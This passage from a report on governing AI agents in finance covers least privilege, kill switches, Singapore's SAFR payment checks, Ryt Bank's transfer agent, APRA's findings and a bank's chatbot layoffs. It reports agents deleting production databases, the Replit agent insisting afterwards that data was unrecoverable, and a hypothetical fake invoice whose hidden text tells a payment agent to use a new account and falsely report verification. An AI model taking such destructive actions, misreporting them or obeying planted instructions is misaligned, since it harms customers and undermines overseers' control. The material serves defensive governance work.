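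Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires, and only for as long as it needs them. Applying this principle would have made the most difference in the Kiro and Replit cases. If neither agent had been able to delete anything in production, Kiro's plan would have failed with an error message and the founder's database would have survived.

The team that runs Kiro's own service has since shown how much an agent can do without such powers. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms with read-only access to AWS accounts. When an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis within 14 minutes, and an engineer then decided what to do. Overall, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information, and the team can put controls on the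 rest. Somarouthu works on the product, so he has an interest in presenting it well, but the division of work is sensible.

An agent that repairs systems has to change them, but it can work on a copy first, and an engineer can then apply the tested change to the real system. For urgent repairs, the company could give it one hour's permission to restart a single service but not to delete anything. A coding agent like Replit's could have full control of a test database and no access to the live one, which is simpler than trying to list every dangerous command.

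Giving OpenClaw the least access means running it on a separate device with a separate account. If the agent follows a malicious instruction, it can damage or reveal only what that account can access. Read-only access reduces the damage but doesn't prevent leaks, so the company should keep confidential files out of the agent's reach.

### A tested way to take an agent offline

A company should be able to stop an agent quickly. IMDA says the kill switch has to be in a separate system that the agent can't access or change, so that the agent can't disable it. The agent's logs need the same separation, so that the company can check the agent's claims against them. In the Replit case, according to Menon, the agent offered explanations after the deletion and insisted that the data was unrecoverable.

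An off switch would probably not have helped the Replit customer, and perhaps not Amazon either, because an agent can delete a system before anyone notices. A rehearsed procedure for restoring the system from a backup would have been more useful. Amazon has not said why the recovery took as long as it did.

The off switch matters more for an agent like OpenClaw, which may run unattended for weeks. Harmful instructions can remain in the agent's memory after an attack, so restarting it is not enough. IMDA advises companies to rebuild the agent from a clean copy and, where necessary, restore the services it was connected to. They should also replace its credentials, since an attacker may have copied them.

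None of the guidance specifies how quickly an agent should stop, so a company has to set its own target and test whether its agents meet it. Suppose the IT department cancels an agent's credentials at 10:00 and finds that the agent was still changing records at 10:40, because one system had given it a pass that was valid for an hour. The company could then make the passes expire after five minutes or have that system check each request against a list of cancelled agents.

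## Payments by AI agents: Ryt Bank and Singapore's checks before execution

A bank that lets AI agents handle payments needs to check each payment before it goes out, because switching off the agent does not bring back money already sent. The simplest check is to ask the customer, as Ryt Bank, a licensed digital bank in Malaysia, does for every transfer its AI agent prepares. In Singapore, the central bank and a group of financial companies have designed automatic checks for agents that work too fast for a person to approve each action.

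### How Ryt Bank's agent prepares a transfer

A Ryt Bank customer can type "Transfer RM10 to Mike" instead of filling in a form. Chua, Tan and colleagues helped to build the system behind this, Ryt AI, and describe it in *Banking Done Right* (2025). Banks elsewhere had mostly used AI assistants to answer questions. According to Computer Weekly's *Ryt Bank taps agentic AI for conversational banking*, Ryt AI was the first conversational AI that a regulator had approved as the main way for customers to make core banking transactions.

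The system first screens the message for abuse and works out what the customer wants. If the customer wants to make a transfer, a payment agent looks for five details: the recipient's name, the bank, the account number or another identifier such as a phone number, the amount and a reference. The system rejects impossible entries, such as an amount of zero, and asks the customer for anything missing. The bank then checks the balance, the transfer limits and the risk of money laundering. Finally, the customer sees a summary and has to choose Approve, Decline or Edit. This is the second of IMDA's four levels, because the agent prepares the payment but stops before execution.

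The agent can also read payment details from a photographed bill or a screenshot of a chat. When Fintech News Malaysia tried an early version, a typed transfer needed only one tap to confirm, but the agent couldn't read screenshots of personal payment QR codes. A misreading that produces a plausible transfer is more dangerous than this kind of failure, which is harmless because the customer knows that no money has moved.

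### What the customer confirms

*Ryt AI*, a page on Ryt Bank's website, shows a sample conversation in which a customer asks to pay RM50 to Amelia. The agent displays her name, the amount and her phone number with the last three digits hidden, above a Confirm button. A customer who reads this would easily notice if the amount were RM500 instead of RM50, but a wrong recipient is harder to spot, especially if the customer knows two Amelias and hasn't memorised either number.

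The recipient's name is a good check only if it comes from the receiving account's records. Ryt's payment agent has instructions to take the name from the customer's message. If the summary just repeats that name, the payment will look right even when the account belongs to someone else.

An ordinary transfer takes five to eight screens and 30 to 45 seconds, according to Chua and colleagues. This is tedious, but the customer has to enter the details. With Ryt AI, a customer who uploads a screenshot may approve an account number without reading it. The managers at Bank of Singapore are in a similar position when they check a memo without having read the file.

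Malaysian rules require a second proof of identity, such as a fingerprint or password, for some payments. Transfers between people need this proof once a payment or the day's total exceeds RM250. A fingerprint shows who approved the transfer, but not whether they read the summary.

At the time of the paper, Ryt AI had more than 50,000 users and handled about 80,000 transactions a month. The bank tolerates invented output in at most 0.5% of high-stakes tasks such as transfers. If all 80,000 transactions were transfers and errors reached that limit, customers would have to catch 400 errors a month. The actual number may be far lower, as Chua and colleagues describe such errors in transactions as rare, though they give no separate rate. Across all logged cases, they report that the AI invented something in fewer than 1.5%, mostly when answering general questions.

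They also say these errors don't affect the payments themselves, partly because customers have to confirm the payments. This assumes that customers notice the errors, and the paper includes no test of whether they do. The bank could test this by planting errors in practice transfers.

### Who pays for a misread request

Chua and colleagues don't say who bears the loss if a customer approves a transfer based on the agent's misreading of a request. That would depend on the bank's terms and Malaysian law, but the customer's approval would affect each side's case.

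Suppose a customer types RM50 and the agent reads it as RM500. If the summary shows RM500 and she approves it, the bank can argue that she authorised the payment, and she can reply that the bank's software introduced the error. If the summary shows RM50 but RM500 leaves her account, the bank has a much weaker case because she never approved that payment. If the money goes to the wrong Amelia, the hidden digits may be the only ones that would have revealed the mistake.

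The bank might also lack the evidence to settle this kind of dispute. To protect privacy, Ryt AI discards the customer's messages, the details it extracted and its decisions when the session ends. The bank would presumably still have a record of a RM500 payment and the customer's approval, but the message that said RM50 might be gone. Chua and colleagues also say that the system provides a verifiable audit trail, but the trail would have to include the original request to settle the dispute. The bank could keep an encrypted copy of the request until the deadline for complaints has passed.

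Customers are worse off with an agent that doesn't wait for confirmation, because they can't press Decline as a Ryt customer can. Lichtenberg (2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars and loses it all when the agent makes an unauthorised leveraged bet. He reports that nobody currently has to repay the user. Researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and elsewhere want to close this gap with a new protection scheme.

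### Singapore's checks before execution

Asking a person to approve each payment becomes impractical when a company's agent makes hundreds a day. On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). MAS worked on the white paper with eight companies, which PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists as Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. SAFR is a design for a runtime check, like the one MSD is building for its most autonomous agents.

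Banks don't have to adopt SAFR, which is an industry reference model. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. MAS's supervisory guidelines on AI risk are separate. Even so, Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, a commentary on the SAFR paper, advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR, because MAS's earlier voluntary frameworks later shaped its supervision.

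### One payment through the four parts

Suppose a furniture importer in Singapore lets its bank's treasury agent pay suppliers. The finance director allows the agent to pay approved suppliers up to S$200,000 at a time, but wants a person to review anything above S$50,000. The bank adds a daily limit of S$500,000. On Tuesday, the agent proposes to pay an approved timber supplier S$40,000 for an invoice due on Friday.

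The agent first fills in what SAFR calls a governance envelope, a structured record of what it wants to do, why, and on what evidence. Here, the evidence is the invoice, the matching order, the delivery note and the account balance. The proposal then goes through four parts, which Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* sets out:

1. **Agent identity.** The system looks up the agent in a register and verifies that the request really comes from it. If an unknown program had sent the same request, the process would end here.
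2. **Controls repository.** This is the bank's rulebook, which combines its own policies, legal requirements and the customer's instructions. The system retrieves the rules that apply to this payment, including the approved suppliers and both limits.
3. **Disposition engine.** The system compares the payment with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes. This payment meets every rule, is below the review threshold and looks normal, so the money leaves without anyone's approval.
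4. **Audit log.** The system records the envelope, the rules it applied, the outcome and the reasons for it. It can add entries but not rewrite old ones, and any tampering should be detectable.

Changing one fact at a time produces the other outcomes:

| Change to the payment | Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | Approve | The S$40,000 leaves immediately |
| The supplier is not on the approved list | Reject | The money stays in the account |
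| The invoice is for S$80,000 | Send to a person | The payment waits for the importer's finance manager |
| It is this supplier's second invoice in a week, though it normally sends one a month | Allow but flag | The S$40,000 leaves immediately, and someone at the bank looks into it later |

The bank and the importer chose these rules, and a more cautious bank might hold the second invoice for review. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors that SAFR uses to set the outcomes: whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. A bank might therefore only flag an odd transfer between two of the importer's own accounts, because it can reverse the transfer, but have a person review a transfer of the same sum to a new supplier abroad.

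Flagging is the weakest of the four outcomes for a payment, because the money has gone before anyone reviews it. It is more useful for finding patterns, such as a supplier sending invoices more and more often.

Referring a payment to a person for review works only if that person responds in time. SAFR criticises the usual methods, such as an email alert or a flag on a dashboard, for having no deadline and leaving no audit record. Under SAFR, the finance manager would get the whole envelope and could compare the invoice with the order. The bank would still have to decide what happens if she hasn't answered by Friday. Holding the payment might cost the importer a late fee, but releasing it would make the review pointless.

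### When the agent's record is false

The envelope comes from the agent, which an attacker may be able to manipulate. For example, a fake invoice could contain hidden text telling the agent to use a new bank account and report that it has verified the change. The resulting envelope could be complete and consistent but false. According to Boksic, the white paper acknowledges this risk.

Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to build the checkpoint. The bank can have the agent produce a record before each action, or it can put a gateway in front of its systems to intercept the agent's requests. The agent's reasons appear in the first record, and the gateway captures what the agent asked the systems to do. A bank that used both could notice if an agent claimed to have verified an account but never contacted the verification service. Boksic also recommends an independent record, though he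 writes for Treblle, which sells software that produces one.

A more basic protection is for the approved list to include account numbers as well as names. The payment to the new account would then fail however convincing the envelope was.

### The pilots

Companies have applied SAFR in three areas, according to Rajah & Tann Asia. In payments and treasury operations, agents carry out routine transactions within preset limits. In wealth management, agents review documents and write structured assessments, much like the agents that draft memos at Bank of Singapore. In client engagement, agents prepare insights and draft material for staff within approved boundaries. The paper includes examples from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC with Bank of Singapore, and Manulife, according to Fintech News Singapore.

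Only the first of these areas involves agents moving money. The other two are closer to advisory use, so even good results there would be little evidence that the checkpoint stops bad payments. Rajah & Tann Asia mentions greater efficiency and faster, more consistent reviews, but gives no figures. Companies have found uses for the framework, but the pilots do not show whether it prevents losses.

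Bryan Keasberry of Fenergo, which sells compliance software, says in The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work* that many banks are still running AI pilots in controlled environments. He expects regulators to want evidence that controls such as SAFR's are effective. A bank could gather some of this evidence by running a mix of known good and bad payments through a copy of its system. If the checkpoint stopped 95 of 100 bad payments but also held up 200 of 1,000 good ones, the bank would know that its rules needed to catch more bad payments and hold up fewer good ones.

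### Terminal 3's monthly authorisation

SAFR doesn't specify how long an agent's authority should last. Terminal 3, a data privacy company based in Hong Kong, renews its payroll agent's authority every month. The agent works out salaries and mandatory contributions, checks expense claims and pays the staff. According to IMDA's case study, the human resources director issues a new digital credential before each payroll run. The credential sets out which employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expenses and a ceiling for the total transfer, which is the sum of base salaries plus a margin.

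All of the agent's actions go through a secure area of the hardware, which blocks any action the credential doesn't allow and records the attempt. Salaries and bank account numbers stay inside this area. The agent sees only reference codes and general reasons for any problem, so it can't leak salary figures even if someone manipulates it.

This design has an advantage over a standing instruction because the agent can't run the next payroll unless someone renews the credential. The importer's agent, by contrast, could go on paying suppliers under rules that everyone has forgotten. A named person also authorises each payroll run, but the director could get used to signing the same credential every month without reading it.

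The ceiling catches large mistakes better than small ones. Suppose base salaries total HK$2 million and the margin is 5%, which makes the ceiling HK$2.1 million. If the agent adds a zero to one salary of HK$40,000, the total rises to HK$2.36 million and the transfer fails. If it pays the same salary twice, the total is HK$2.04 million, which is under the ceiling, so Terminal 3 needs another check that limits each person to one salary. The case study gives no error rates or other results.

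### A permitted payment can be a bad decision

NTU, a university in Singapore, gives the example of an agent told to buy 100 pens for less than US$10 each (NTU, 2026). The agent finds them at US$8 each, then finds a batch of 1,000 at US$4 each, and proposes to buy the batch and resell the pens the user doesn't need. The price is within the limit, but the user would spend US$4,000 instead of US$800 and have 900 pens to resell.

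Anyone who anticipated this mistake could easily have prevented it by limiting the whole order to US$1,000, enough for 100 pens at the maximum price. SAFR's check for unusual actions might also have sent the order to a person, if the system knew how many pens the user normally bought.

A bad payment that looks ordinary is harder to prevent. Suppose the importer's timber is rotten, and the warehouse manager phones the purchasing department to complain. The invoice, order and delivery note are all genuine, so the agent pays the S$40,000 and the importer loses its best means of getting the supplier to replace the wood. SAFR includes controls on the quality of an agent's evidence, but in this case nobody has recorded the rot in the system. The importer could let warehouse staff put invoices on hold, and have the agent pay on the due date instead of three days early.

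Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, warns in The Business Times' *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (2026) that agents "do not always know when an instruction no longer makes sense". He recommends telling them the purpose of an instruction as well as the target, and giving someone the explicit job of questioning their assumptions. An agent told that the importer wants usable timber might check whether it had passed inspection. But the agent can also misinterpret the purpose, so stating it can't replace the limits.

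### Permitted payments can add up to a harmful one

The finance director wants a person to review payments above S$50,000. If the supplier splits its S$80,000 invoice into two of S$40,000, the agent pays both without review. The agent might also make 12 payments of S$40,000 to different suppliers in one day. Their total of S$480,000 is within the bank's daily limit, but could leave the importer unable to pay its staff on Friday.

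SAFR includes exposure limits among the controls. For the importer, these could cap the total paid to each supplier in a week and preserve the minimum balance needed for payroll. Such limits have to count payments still in progress. Otherwise, two agents could each see that S$50,000 of the daily limit remains and both spend it.

In Malaysia, whether a customer must give a second proof of identity depends on the day's total for transfers to other people, but on the size of each payment for merchants. If a Ryt customer sends RM200 to each of two friends, the second transfer brings the day's total to RM400 and requires a fingerprint or password. Five payments of RM200 to shops would need five confirmations but no second proof of identity, although they add up to RM1,000.

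A limit also works only on payments visible to the system that enforces it. If the importer's agent uses accounts at two banks, each bank may approve its share of the spending even if the total exceeds the limit. The importer would have to track the total itself.

### Who writes and updates the rules

In an ordinary payment process, a manager can refuse a payment that seems wrong even if no rule forbids it. With automatic approval, people have to exercise much of that judgment earlier, when they write the rules. Whoever sets the review threshold at S$50,000 is in effect approving every normal payment below it that passes the other checks.

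SAFR leaves this work to each institution. Its rulebook is configurable, and the audit log shows which rules applied to a payment, so staff can find and correct the rule that let a bad payment through, though usually only after the loss. To prevent losses, each rule needs an owner and a review date. At the importer, the purchasing manager could remove suppliers the company no longer uses, and the finance director could review the limits every quarter. The person who adds a supplier shouldn't also be able to raise its limit.

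The rules become harder to manage when the agent belongs to the customer instead of the bank. In November 2026, MAS announced a second phase of SAFR, including a common "know your agent" protocol that will give banks information about an agent's identity, origins, reliability and authority, and whom it represents. MAS is also setting up a sandbox for controlled trials of agents that manage company cash or make payments. In the cash management trial, the company sets its agent's mandate and the bank sets the controls, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*.

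Until such channels exist, some people are giving agents their banking passwords, which MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advises against. When he announced the protocol, he asked, "If agents transact incorrectly or beyond their instruction, who bears responsibility?" The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* reports the question but no answer from him. Bankers and fintech executives interviewed for The Straits Times' *Pay for goods or bills with an AI agent?* want better consumer education, and some suggest testing whether customers are ready to use payment agents. These measures might reduce badly worded instructions, but they wouldn't help a customer whose agent misread a clear one.

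The importer and its bank could settle part of this in their contract. The importer might bear the loss if it forgot to remove a supplier, and the bank might bear it if its system failed to apply the S$200,000 limit. They would also have to agree on who covers the loss when both sets of rules worked as written but the agent still made a bad payment.

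## What Australia's prudential regulator found in banks and insurers

Most accounts of how companies control their AI come from the companies themselves or from firms that sell them software. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the soundness of the country's financial institutions, has less reason to present companies favourably. In late 2025 it examined how a group of large institutions used AI, and on 30 April 2026 it published its findings in a letter to every firm it regulates.

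### Weaknesses in the largest firms

APRA (2026) looked at some of the largest banks, insurers and superannuation trustees (the companies that run Australians' retirement funds), all of which were adopting AI. Many were already trialling or introducing it in areas such as software engineering, loan processing, customer service and claims triage (sorting insurance claims by urgency or type).

The boards of banks and insurers were keen on AI's benefits, but many directors still lacked the technical knowledge to challenge management on the risks. Boards also relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries, without examining how unpredictably a model might behave or how its failure would affect critical operations. For example, a vendor's slides are likely to show how many claims a system can sort in an hour, but not how a delayed claim affects a family whose house has flooded.

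Firms tended to treat AI as "just another technology". As a result, they had weak controls for monitoring models after launch, managing changes to them and retiring them. Few checked continuously for problems such as drift, a gradual decline in a model's performance. Most relied instead on occasional reviews of samples. If an insurer tests its claims system every March and the supplier updates the model in April, a new fault could go unnoticed for 11 months. Sampling can still work if the insurer does it throughout the year.

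Firms had not adapted their identity and access management systems for non-human users such as AI agents. Amazon's Kiro outage exposed the same gap. Staff were also using AI tools outside approved controls. In many cases, firms had only a written policy or checks after the event, with no technical barrier to such use.

Some firms depended on a single provider for many of their AI uses, and few had shown they could replace a critical provider. Contracts often lacked terms on audits, model updates and incident reports. When AI was built into other software, firms couldn't always see which model it used or which other suppliers were involved.

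Many internal auditors lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, particularly agents and automated decisions. Audits often came after the systems were in use.

### No names and no numbers

The letter doesn't name the firms APRA examined or state how many there were, and it uses words such as "many", "some" and "few" instead of counts. If APRA examined 12 firms, the "few" with a tested exit plan could be one or three. Readers also can't tell whether the weaknesses were concentrated in a handful of badly run firms or spread across all of them, or whether insurers did worse than banks.

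The letter also doesn't support an estimate for the whole industry, because APRA deliberately chose large firms, which have more money for specialists than a small credit union but probably also more AI to control. APRA describes its method only as a targeted engagement and a "deep-dive exercise", so it is unclear whether it tested any systems or relied on documents and interviews. The letter doesn't link any weakness to a loss or a harmed customer. Without a count from 2025, nobody outside APRA can measure whether firms have improved.

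A customer can't use the letter to choose a bank, but it is still good evidence that well-resourced firms under close supervision had serious gaps.

### What APRA expects firms to do

APRA said in its media release that it was not proposing new requirements "at this stage". Its existing standards on matters such as operational risk and information security apply to AI. It threatened stronger supervision and, where appropriate, enforcement against firms that manage AI risks badly.

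Suppose an insurer uses an agent to sort new claims into urgent, routine and suspected fraud. It could meet five of APRA's expectations like this:

| APRA expects | What the insurer could do |
|---|---|
| An inventory of AI tools and uses | List the agent, its owner and any AI built into the claims software |
| Human involvement in high-risk decisions | Have an assessor decide whether to treat a claim as suspected fraud |
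| Triggers for intervention | Pause the agent if assessors move more than 5% of its routine claims to the urgent queue |
| A fallback for critical operations | Keep enough trained staff to sort claims by hand |
| A credible way to replace a critical supplier | Run a sample of claims through another provider's model every year |

APRA's letter doesn't define a high-risk decision, and decisions that seem low-risk can do serious harm. Marking a claim as routine, for example, might leave someone without a roof for a month. The letter also doesn't specify how much time or information a human reviewer should have, so an insurer could satisfy the wording with an assessor who approves each fraud label in ten seconds.

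A firm could meet the fallback expectation only on paper more easily than it could any other. Suppose 2,000 claims arrive each day after a storm and a person needs six minutes to sort one. Without the agent, the work takes 200 hours a day. If the insurer has kept five people who know how to do it, and each works seven hours, they can sort 350 claims a day, and the backlog grows by 1,650. An insurer therefore has to decide how many experienced staff to keep before it counts the savings from the agent.

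### Decisions to settle before an incident

On 8 May, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies' conduct and financial markets, sent its own letter about AI and cyber attacks. The two regulators then held nine roundtables in June and July with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations. APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), published on 27 August, summarises the discussions.

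The paper is mostly about attackers who use AI, but it also warns that a firm's own agents may take unintended actions. In *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI*, the Australian law firm Corrs points out that this kind of failure can happen without an attacker, and considers it the kind boards are least likely to have thought about.

The paper's most useful advice for companies with agents is that boards should settle, before anything goes wrong, who can escalate a problem, shut a system down, decide what to restore first and speak to the public, and then test those decisions under pressure. If a bank's payment agent starts sending money to the wrong accounts at two on a Sunday morning, the engineer on duty needs to know whether she may stop all payments without first reaching an executive.

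The regulators suggest crisis exercises as evidence of preparation, along with signs that AI risk has changed a decision about governance, investment or how much risk to accept. These are better evidence than a board discussion of AI, which may change nothing. But the paper reports what participants said at meetings, not the results of a second inspection, so it doesn't show whether firms had closed the gaps APRA found in 2025.

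APRA has since made AI part of its regular work. Its August 2026 corporate plan includes requirements on AI governance and reviews of operational risk, according to *APRA sharpens insurer scrutiny on AI, cyber and climate risk* (Cueto, 2026). In November, *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks* (Recamara, 2026) reported that APRA's 2027 stress test would, for the first time, model disruption caused by AI. It also reported that 80 of the top 100 service providers were offshore.

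A test of the whole system could reveal a problem that firms can't find by testing alone. Suppose three banks depend on the same AI provider, and each plans to switch to the same alternative if that provider fails. Each plan may work in a separate test, but the alternative may not have enough capacity for all three banks at once.

### Executives' personal accountability

When one of these controls fails, Australian law makes it harder for a financial firm to claim that nobody was in charge. The *Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023* requires banks, insurers and superannuation trustees to divide responsibility for every part of their business among registered "accountable persons". These are mainly people with senior executive responsibility for the firm or a substantial part of it. A "use case owner" like the one at PwC Singapore might be too junior to qualify.

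The regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and superannuation trustees since March 2025. According to ASIC and APRA's *Financial Accountability Regime* (2026), a draft update of their guide, an accountable person must act with honesty, integrity, skill, care and diligence, and be open with the regulators. They must also take reasonable steps to prevent harm to the firm's prudential standing or reputation, and to prevent material breaches of certain laws.

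Larger firms, such as banks with more than A$20 billion in assets, must give the regulators a statement of each person's responsibilities and a map showing how those responsibilities fit together. Firms that breach their obligations risk a civil penalty, and executives who breach theirs can lose variable pay, such as a bonus, or be disqualified.

Suppose a bank's AI agent rejects loan applications from people with two jobs because it counts only one salary. The head of lending runs the loan business, the head of technology runs the system, and the chief risk officer oversees the checks. The regime requires each of them to take reasonable steps, but doesn't make them liable for every mistake the agent makes. The head of lending would have a weak case if she had seen only the vendor's presentation, and a stronger one if she had tested the agent on unusual applications and acted on the results.

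The map might not show which of the three had to run that test. MinterEllison's *FAR is live*, a law firm's commentary, argues that many firms drew their maps before generative AI became part of their core services. A map from early 2024 may list lending and technology separately without showing who is accountable for an agent that does both. The regulators warn that registering large numbers of less senior staff can dilute accountability, so naming more people won't necessarily help.

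The regime is also designed to protect the financial system more than individual borrowers. Wrongly rejecting a few loan applicants may not be a material breach, and cutting an executive's bonus doesn't reverse the rejections. A separate disclosure rule covers telling customers that a computer made the decision.

### Directors' duty of care

Directors in all industries, not only finance, have their own duties under section 180 of Australia's Corporations Act, which requires them to use the care and diligence that a reasonable person would in their position. Corrs reads the Federal Court's 2026 decision in *ASIC v Bekier*, about the casino operator Star, as confirming that this duty includes overseeing risks from technology. Superannuation directors must meet a higher standard, that of a prudent director of a retirement fund.

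A board doesn't have to approve each of an agent's actions, just as it doesn't approve every loan. Corrs says the central question is whether the information reaching the board gives it an adequate view of AI in the company. Directors may rely on reports from others, but they have to ask questions and assess how reliable the reports are. They can also use AI to inform their own decisions, as long as they don't treat its output as the decision.

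The business judgment rule gives directors some protection when a decision turns out badly. Under the rule, a director meets the duty of care by acting in good faith for a proper purpose, having no material personal interest, being properly informed, and rationally believing the decision is in the company's interests. Corrs thinks the rule is unlikely to protect a director who followed an AI recommendation without understanding its basis or limits.

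The same reasoning probably applies to approving an agent. Suppose the boards of two banks each allow an agent to grant small business loans, and each bank loses A$5 million. One board approved the agent after a 20-minute demonstration. The other had seen its error rate on 5,000 past applications, limited the total it could lend and asked for monthly reports. Only the second board would have a good argument that it was properly informed.

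How far courts will go is uncertain. The clearest precedent is a 2022 cybersecurity case in which the Federal Court found that the financial firm RI Advice had breached its licence obligations through inadequate security. The Governance Institute of Australia expects ASIC to take a similar view of AI (*Governance in the age of agentic AI*, 2026). But RI Advice had admitted the facts, and the finding was against the company, so the case gives limited guidance on what an individual director must do.

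### Deploying an agent as an act of delegation

The Governance Institute is an association for people who work in governance and risk management. Its paper includes a chapter by SEEK, a job-advertising company that operates in eight markets and runs about 50 AI services. SEEK describes deploying an agent as "an act of delegation, not a technology adoption".

A company that treats an AI agent as a tool tests the software, controls the versions and manages access. But an agent can perform its task without error and still do something the company never meant to authorise, so a company that treats it as a delegate also has to decide how much authority to give it, who supervises it and when it must hand a case to a person.

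The consultancy EthicAI, which wrote another chapter, recommends a written statement of authority for each agent, approved by the board and executives. For an agent that waives credit card fees, it might look like this:

| Part of the statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Decisions the agent may take | Waive a late payment fee |
| Financial limits | A$50 per customer and A$10,000 a day |
| When to hand over to a person | The customer mentions losing a job or makes a complaint |
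| Decisions reserved for people | Changing a credit limit or closing an account |

This gives an auditor something definite to test. If the agent waives A$80, it has exceeded its authority, even if the customer is happy with the decision. The board of a large bank can't realistically approve hundreds of such statements, but it could approve those for agents that affect customers or move money, and set the maximum authority that managers may give other agents.

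The analogy with an employee fails when something goes wrong. The law firm Mallesons, which wrote the paper's legal chapter, thinks Australian courts are likely to treat an agent as part of a company's IT systems. The company then couldn't disown the agent's actions as it might those of an employee who exceeded his authority. This position is untested in Australian courts, but a company would be unwise to rely on the statement of authority as a defence against a customer. The statement is useful for preventing unauthorised actions and showing who authorised the others.

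SEEK also responds to unapproved tools by letting any employee build agents on an internal platform, where an agent can access only what its builder may already see. Staff start with few permissions and get more after an assessment. SEEK says the risk from unapproved tools "appears contained" because the official platform is easier to use and more capable, but it gives no figures. This approach seems more promising than the written policies APRA criticised, since it gives staff less reason to use unapproved tools.

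EthicAI also recommends, less convincingly, that companies record an agent's written reasoning so that auditors can see what led to an action. IMDA warns that such reasoning may not reflect how the agent actually reached its decision, so records of the data it used and the actions it took are better evidence.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

A company can also rely too heavily on a claim about what its AI has achieved. In June 2025, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, introduced a voice bot on its customer enquiries line. The bot asked callers what they needed and passed them to a specialist where appropriate, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. MPA's *CBA culls jobs for AI ahead of Productivity Roundtable* reports that it also handled identity checks and account balances.

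In July, Commonwealth Bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because of its AI chatbot, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the chatbot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Union members said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports that the union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, arguing that the bank was not being open about call volumes.

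The bank reversed the decision in August, after a review that took three weeks according to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. It said its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised, promised to review its processes, and let the 45 employees choose whether to stay, move to another job or leave with a payment.

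That statement doesn't identify which considerations the bank had missed. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, management admitted that it hadn't properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months. The union was a party to the dispute, but its account fits the bank's decision to keep the staff.

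At the annual meeting in October, the chairman, Paul O'Malley, told Kathryn Sullivan, one of the 45 employees, "We made a mistake". Sullivan said some of the jobs offered back were not the ones people had lost, according to Rose in *Bank admits 'mistake' over worker who lost job to AI*. O'Malley spoke for the bank as a whole, and neither he nor the earlier statement named the person responsible for the assessment.

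### What management needed to know about the calls

The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls, because a bot can take 2,000 calls a week away from staff while the total number of calls rises by more than that.

Even if calls had not risen, saving 2,000 a week was weak grounds for cutting 45 jobs. That is about 44 calls per job per week, or nine per working day, and identity checks and balance enquiries are usually short. The bot may also have saved time on the calls it passed on, for example by identifying the customer first. The bank needed to measure both effects and compare them with the growth in demand.

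Suppose staff took 50,000 calls a week before the bot, averaging six minutes each, and each full-time job provides 30 hours on the phone:

| Change | Effect on staff time per week | Equivalent in jobs |
|---|---:|---:|
| The bot handles 2,000 three-minute calls | −100 hours | −3 |
| It shortens the other 48,000 calls by a minute | −800 hours | −27 |
| Demand then rises by 10% | +410 hours | +14 |
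| Overall | −490 hours | −16 |

In this invented case the bot succeeds, but it replaces 16 jobs, not 45. The number of calls it handles accounts for only three of them.

The bank could have measured the bot's effect by sending a random tenth of callers straight to staff and comparing them with the rest. A general rise in calls would affect both groups, so it wouldn't hide any reduction in work due to the bot. The bank should also have counted how many people phoned again within a week, because a bot that sends callers away unsatisfied appears to reduce work. If 10% of the direct callers and 12% of the bot's callers phoned again, the bank could use one week of 50,000 calls to estimate the difference at between about 1 and 3 percentage points.

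The bot had been running for no more than two months when the bank announced the cuts, which was too short a period to forecast demand because call volumes vary over the year. Management also had simpler evidence in the department's workload. If team leaders were answering phones and staff were working overtime, the department did not have 45 people to spare, whatever the bot's figures showed.

The bank could have limited the harm from a mistake, too. It had about 220 open frontline jobs in its retail division at the time, so it could have moved staff into them gradually and brought them back if the queues grew. It could also have worked out how many callers would wait, and for how long, if the bot failed on a busy morning.

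Employees provided the check that worked in this case. They could see the queues and had a union to take their case to a tribunal. Contractors abroad may have neither advantage. In July 2026, Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* cited a Bloomberg report that hundreds of people supporting the bank's online chat through Nutun, a Johannesburg outsourcing company, had lost their jobs as AI took over more conversations. The bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, had written in May that "some work will be done by smaller teams", according to The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams*.

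The bank's newer figure looks stronger. About 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 were resolved in the messaging channel, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. To know how many chat staff this replaces, the bank would still need to check how many of those customers phoned the next day with the same problem.

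## Who is bound by what a machine does: court rulings in Singapore and Hangzhou

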